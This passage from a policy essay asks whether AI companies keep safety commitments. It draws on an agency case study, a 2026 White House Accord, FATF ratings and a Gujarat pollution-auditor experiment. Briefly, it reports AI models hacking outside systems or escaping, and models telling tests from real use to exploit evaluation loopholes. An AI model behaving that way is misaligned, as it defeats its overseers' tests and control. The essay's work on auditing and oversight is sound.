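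The most instructive of these cases is a government agency in a post-communist country, which the sociologist András Tilcsik followed over several years in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010). Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a new budgeting procedure. The officials who ran the agency objected because the procedure clashed with their convictions about how to make such decisions. They accepted it formally but went on deciding budgets much as before, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

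But to keep up the appearance of following the official procedure, the agency needed people who could operate it and produce documents that would satisfy outsiders, so it recruited people with the right training. These recruits sincerely thought the procedure was the proper way to draw up a budget, and they wanted the agency to use it. As the agency's staff changed, people who shared this view became more numerous and influential, while the old leadership lost power. Eventually the agency began to budget in the way its documents described.

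Tilcsik found one way an office created for show can come to change the real work. Managers who adopt a rule insincerely may need people who believe in it to administer it, and those people sometimes gain power.

An AI company that hires a safety team to satisfy a regulator could get the same surprise. People who apply for such jobs often believe in the work, and once hired they see test results that outsiders don't. Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic, where the company's old policy changed other teams' priorities, but Anthropic wrote that policy itself and, as far as anyone knows, meant to follow it.

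The recruits in Tilcsik's agency changed its practice only after they and their allies had gained power over budgets. A safety team usually only advises the people who make decisions. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who saw the problem and cared about it but couldn't make the company act. A company can also remove such people much faster than a ministry can. OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling very capable AI in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, as its two leaders left.

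So an outsider learns little from the existence of a safety team. It would be more useful to know whether its members can hold back a release, whether any of them have risen to senior posts, and how many have quit.

Tilcsik studied one agency and one rule, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. A researcher is also more likely to write about an agency that changed than about one where the recruits gave up and left. Younger officials with different training might have replaced the old leadership even without the new procedure, because the whole country was moving away from communism. The people who run a budgeting procedure can also carry out much of it themselves, but a safety team can't keep a promise to delay a product unless the rest of the company cooperates.

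| Condition | Rating | Best test | AI record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost relative to rivals | Well supported for cost, little evidence on rivals | 20 studies of how far a directive departs from existing policy | Points the same way |
| Capacity | Mixed, close to well supported | 18 studies of administrative efficiency | Weak support |
| Reward or penalty that continues | Mixed | What new EU members did after accession | No fines yet |
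| People with a stake | Mixed | Case studies of how states apply rules, and Tilcsik's agency | A few accounts, which conflict |
| Verification | Mixed | Chemical plants before and after compulsory certification | No comparison yet |
| Precise wording | Untested | 11 studies of complex directives, ten of them on transposition | Makes breaches visible |

### Applying the conditions to the White House Accord

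On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).) The Accord contained no penalties or dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for it, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes it as a "nonbinding accord".

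By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and, in Stan's summary of the White House statement, should "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The only penalty the White House can threaten is future regulation, and companies have reason to doubt that it would follow through. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the administration had fallen behind on its own AI orders, including one that required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that AI executives and investors were also among the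 largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, and his wife gave the committee $25 million.

Public opinion, however, puts pressure on the companies to comply. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. When the companies signed the Accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. If he creates the board and gives it access to the companies, the Accord would have a permanent monitor, which would make real compliance more likely.

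The steps due in December cost little for companies of this size. All six have the same deadlines, so none falls behind the others by hiring an auditor on time. Holding back a model would cost more, and a company might have to do that later if the auditor found a control that didn't work and needed fixing. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers didn't sign, so they would be free to release their models in the meantime.

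The dates are exact, but "minimum internal standards" could mean a demanding set of tests or two pages of principles. The December wording on safety teams is also looser than the September text. As Mascellino describes the Accord, the internal team is supposed to check that the company's controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. A team that merely "monitors model safety" could also run the controls, and would then be checking its own work.

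Money isn't an obstacle for any of the six, but time and expertise may be. They had four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor, and no standard method exists for auditing a frontier model. xAI has the furthest to go, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in mid-2026 that it had a meaningful safety team. (The December commitments list it as SpaceX, its parent company.)

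The Accord creates jobs for people with a stake in it, as the budgeting rule did in the agency Tilcsik studied, but it doesn't specify who can stop a release. Independent directors also have limited power at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

The auditor provides some verification, but the company chooses the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The public may never learn what the auditor found.

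Together, these conditions suggest that the companies will meet most of the deadlines and that the deadlines will change little in the first half of 2027. The forecasts in the table are judgements based on the record of earlier commitments.

| Commitment | Forecast | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team, 31 December | All six report one. At most of them, it consists largely of existing staff | A company misses the date, or most create a separate team that can block a release |
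| External auditor, 31 December | At least five hire one by the end of January. No full audit is public by 30 June 2027 | Two or more have no auditor by the end of January, or an audit published by June identifies failed controls |
| Roadmap, 31 December | All six publish one, mostly restating existing plans | Several include dated, measurable targets that they hadn't already announced |
| Minimum standards, 31 January | All six report having them. Few go beyond the company's existing framework | A company delays a release by 30 June because it hasn't met its new standards |
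| Board committee meeting, 31 January | Most hold one, and few disclose what it decided | A committee publicly orders a change that management had resisted |

The signatories are more likely to carry out one part of the Accord, their agreement to make sure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents before signing, and Anthropic alone had reported four. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new investigations, so these companies have strong reasons of their own to tighten their test environments, much as chemical companies had reasons to prevent accidents. They will probably do so, and the Accord will probably have little to do with it. This forecast would be wrong if another model escaped in 2027 and its developer turned out to have left known gaps in monitoring.

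If the auditors turn out to matter, it will be hard to tell whether the Accord was responsible. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so a signatory covered by that law would soon have needed an auditor anyway. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, offer a rough comparison. If they hire auditors and set up similar board committees at about the same time, the Accord probably made little difference. It is more likely to have changed something if the six signatories act a year earlier and give their auditors access that neither Microsoft nor Amazon gives anyone.

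## How can outsiders check whether a commitment is carried out?

Before checking a commitment, an outsider should decide what would count as evidence that the company kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that the commitment spell this out, but few AI commitments do. Suppose a company promises to test every new frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and to hold back any that cross a set threshold. The table traces that promise from the document to its effect on risk.

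### A monitoring scheme for testing before release

| Stage | Evidence | Who can get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Every dated version of the framework | Anyone who saves copies | A company can weaken the text and then follow it perfectly |
| Preparation | Budget, computing time and staff for testing, and the names of people who can stop a release | Board members, auditors, some regulators | A large team may have no authority, or spend its time on other work |
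| Practice | Test records that show dates and model versions, set against release dates | Auditors and some regulators (the public gets a summary) | The test may be too gentle, or staff may run it on an earlier version |
| Response | Minutes and messages about the release decision | Auditors, courts, whistleblowers | People may settle the hard questions in conversation |
| Effect | Incident reports, and outside researchers' tests of the released model | Regulators, victims, anyone who can use the model | Severe incidents are rare, and companies that look harder find more |

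Saving the documents takes little effort, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. The July 2023 White House text covers only models beyond the industry's frontier, so it might exempt a company that trails the market leaders. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House changed the scope when a second group signed that September. The new text covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the same company would have to test each new flagship.

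Budgets and staff numbers show whether a company could do what it promised. They are more useful tracked over time than as a single figure. If a company releases twice as many models as last year with the same number of testers, each model probably gets less testing, unless the company has automated much of the work.

To check the test itself, a monitor needs four dates: when training ended, when staff saved the version they tested, when they finished testing, and when anyone first used the model, including the company's own employees. Suppose a company releases a model on 20 March and reports that it completed its biology tests on 10 March. If staff tested a version saved on 24 February and training continued until 8 March, they tested an earlier version than the one the company released.

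Complete records of an honest test can still mislead outsiders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. A monitor should therefore ask what the testers did to rule this out, and whether the model behaved the same way after release as it did in testing.

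Interviews help to explain the records. The monitor should ask a tester and a product manager separately to go through the last release day by day, then compare their accounts. Asking "Do you follow the framework?" is less useful, because almost everyone will say yes. The monitor should also choose whom to interview, because the company would probably offer people who speak well of it.

Whistleblowers may know about things that were never recorded, such as a manager's request to rerun a test until the model passed. But each sees only part of the company, and some have a grievance. The absence of whistleblowers is weak evidence that the company is keeping its commitment, since employees may fear for their jobs or be bound by confidentiality agreements.

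Incident counts are easy to misread because a company that watches its models closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't. A low count can therefore mean good safety or poor monitoring. Infringement data on new EU member states had a similar flaw.

### Warning signs

Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation, but a monitor who sees several at one company should look closer.

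- The company rewrites a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.
- Safety reports appear after the models they describe, or don't identify the version that staff tested.
- Results cluster just inside the limit.
- The company has never delayed, restricted or changed a model because of a test.
- The company replaces an auditor after a critical report, or narrows what the next one may examine.
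- Safety documents get longer while the time between the end of training and release gets shorter.
- Testers can't name anyone who would have to listen to them.

Results just inside the limit deserve particular attention, because pollution auditors in India produced exactly this pattern by making up their readings.

### Two grades for every country

Governments already have a formal method for assessing anti-money-laundering rules separately from their results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard in 40 recommendations. Experts from other governments visit a country and give it two sets of grades. The first set has one grade for each recommendation and covers technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the required laws, regulations and powers. The second has 11 grades for effectiveness, one for each result that the whole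 system is supposed to produce.

For example, a country can earn a good grade for its law by requiring companies to record who really owns them. To earn a good grade for effectiveness, it has to show that criminals find it hard to hide behind shell companies there and that investigators can get accurate ownership information quickly.

Both scales have four levels, and the top two count as satisfactory. FATF (2022) compared the results for the 120 countries and territories reviewed since 2013.

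| | Satisfactory on laws | Satisfactory on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF's own members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional sister bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |
| All 120, company ownership only | 52% | 9% |

The gap is wide everywhere, but the table exaggerates it. FATF updated the grades for laws when countries fixed their legislation after a review, while the effectiveness grades still date from the review. For the recommendation on assessing risk, the share of satisfactory grades rose from about half at the first review to 75% after these updates. The effectiveness grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement and on how well a country can document its results. They don't measure how much money criminals launder, an amount nobody knows.

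FATF still publishes the two sets of ratings separately, in its *Consolidated assessment ratings*. It also visits a country before releasing it from closer monitoring. In June 2026 FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed the reforms it promised in October 2023, but still wanted a visit to verify that Bulgaria had started to apply them and was keeping them up.

An AI monitor could use the same two grades, one for the framework's text and one for the company's testing, but should not average them. If an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, a company with an excellent framework and no testing would average a C, the same as a company that is mediocre at both.

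### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Someone has to judge whether a company carries out its commitments, and in most industries the company chooses and pays that person. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the company doesn't choose or pay its auditor.

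Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

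The researchers randomly moved about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system that changed four things.

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900), enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
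- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from the plants' boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. A narrow band just under the limit contained 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers'. If the plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

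The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some cheating continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The drop came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose from 57% by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

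Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because the regulator was much harsher with them. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing wasn't randomised. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the fall in pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Two years may also be too short for auditors and engineers to learn to collude. Still, a randomised experiment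 is better evidence on auditors' incentives than anything available for AI.

### How many checks are enough?

The engineers in Gujarat repeated one reading in five, and a monitor of AI companies would also have to decide how much to check. Suppose that 10% of a large number of releases break the testing rule, and that the monitor picks releases at random and recognises every breach. Each check has a 90% chance of finding no breach, so ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If the monitor recognises only half of the breaches, that chance falls to 40% (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

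| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one breach | Same, if the monitor recognises only half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 22 | 90% | 68% |
| 45 | 99% | 90% |

If each check is half as likely to catch a violation, the monitor needs about twice as many checks. The calculation also assumes that the releases to be checked are chosen at random. If the company decides which releases the monitor sees, 45 clean checks may be no evidence that it kept the commitment.

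A company can pass every check and still breach its commitment fairly often. If 22 checks that never miss a breach all find none, the true breach rate could still be almost 13%, because a company with that rate would pass all 22 about one time in 20.

These figures give the chance of discovering that a problem exists. A company deciding whether to skip a test cares about the chance that the monitor catches that particular breach, which is much lower. If the monitor checks 22 of 100 releases, that chance is 22%, or 11% if the monitor misses half the breaches in the releases it checks. In the earlier invented example, the test cost the company 6, so the fine would have to exceed 27 to make testing worthwhile at 22%, and 54 at 11%.

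If a developer releases only a few frontier models a year, the monitor should check all of them. Sampling is more useful within each release, where there may be hundreds of test runs to repeat.

### Who audits AI companies now

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessors in January 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gave them more access, it did so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely saw, and it could strongly influence what they examined, when they examined it and what they published.

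Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company was deceiving them about something important, so no audit available today offers that assurance. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but this conclusion does little to promote audits.

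Few standards govern these audits. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hires a firm that helped design its controls could therefore meet the same commitment as one that submits to a demanding outside review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need rules to protect them from careless competitors. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, and the second article is also by someone in the business, so both have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms. But audit prices in Gujarat were too low to pay for the measurements, which suggests that the worry about undercutting is justified.

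The first standards mostly suit corporate customers. Desai mentions a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' association AICPA, which combines an established type of examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A bank may be able to use the results to judge whether an agent is safe to use with its customers, but the offering isn't designed to check whether a developer tested its next frontier model for the ability to help with biological weapons.

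Developers usually pay their own auditors, and each signatory of the Accord is to hire its own by 31 December. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. California's law rests on the assumption that the state can verify what companies report, but according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, the state still has to improve its ability to carry out evaluations.

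The Gujarat experiment suggests one alternative. A state that requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could in principle collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself and pay them from those fees. Companies could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report. This part of the experiment would carry over well to AI, because it depends on who controls the auditor's income and has little to do with pollution.

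Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. An AI auditor also has to learn how a complicated company works before judging it, so assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in settings like this. They add that auditors in a small market have more reputation to lose, but that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

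Back-checks would be even harder. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat it a few days later, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon. A second team could at least repeat a random sample of the first team's tests, provided the developer keeps an exact copy of the version tested. It should also run some tests of its own, because the two teams' results could agree only because both used the same weak test.

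The two systems differ most in what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, whereas an auditor who finds a serious failure under the Accord reports it to a committee of the company's own board. If AI companies behave like the plants just over the limit, better auditors will make the reports more honest but change little else.

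### Does monitoring just produce box-ticking?

Companies learn what monitors count and produce more of it, which is a serious objection to any monitoring scheme. Bromley and Powell expected outside scrutiny to have this effect when the goal is hard to measure. Staff who could be improving a test spend their time documenting it. If a company has 30 testers and each spends one day of a five-day week answering auditors' questions, it loses the work of six full-time testers.

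Reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) require each country to assess its own money-laundering risks. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment within a year of the reviewers' visit, and for more than half it was their first. Many had no time to act on their findings before the reviewers arrived. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and don't focus on results.

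But the reviews probably also led many countries to produce those assessments, and a country that has studied its risks is better placed to reduce them. Among FATF's members, most of them richer countries, 82% had a satisfactory grade for acting on their risks, compared with 19% of other countries. Nobody has shown how much of that difference is due to monitoring, since the members also had more money and expertise.

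FATF has responded by giving more weight to results. In its new round of reviews, countries receive a roadmap of key actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). Follow-up reviews are supposed to check what a country has done about its main weaknesses. The round is too recent to show whether this works.

Gujarat is the best evidence that monitoring can improve more than the paperwork. The old system was little more than a formality. Reports showed pollution readings just under the limit, and the regulator barely looked at them. The new system added no forms but sent a second person to take the same measurement, and the dirtiest plants began to pollute less.

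This is a reason to require fewer reports from AI companies and more repeated tests. Auditors should be free to choose their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, because a company can prepare for a fixed list. An audit should expire when the model changes significantly, or a company could keep displaying a certificate for a model it no longer sells.

None of this helps if the test can't detect the danger. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might help, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could arrange for an auditor to receive a version of a model with one safeguard switched off, or one that developers have trained to have a harmless hidden ability. If the auditor doesn't report the change, either the auditor skipped the test or the test doesn't work.
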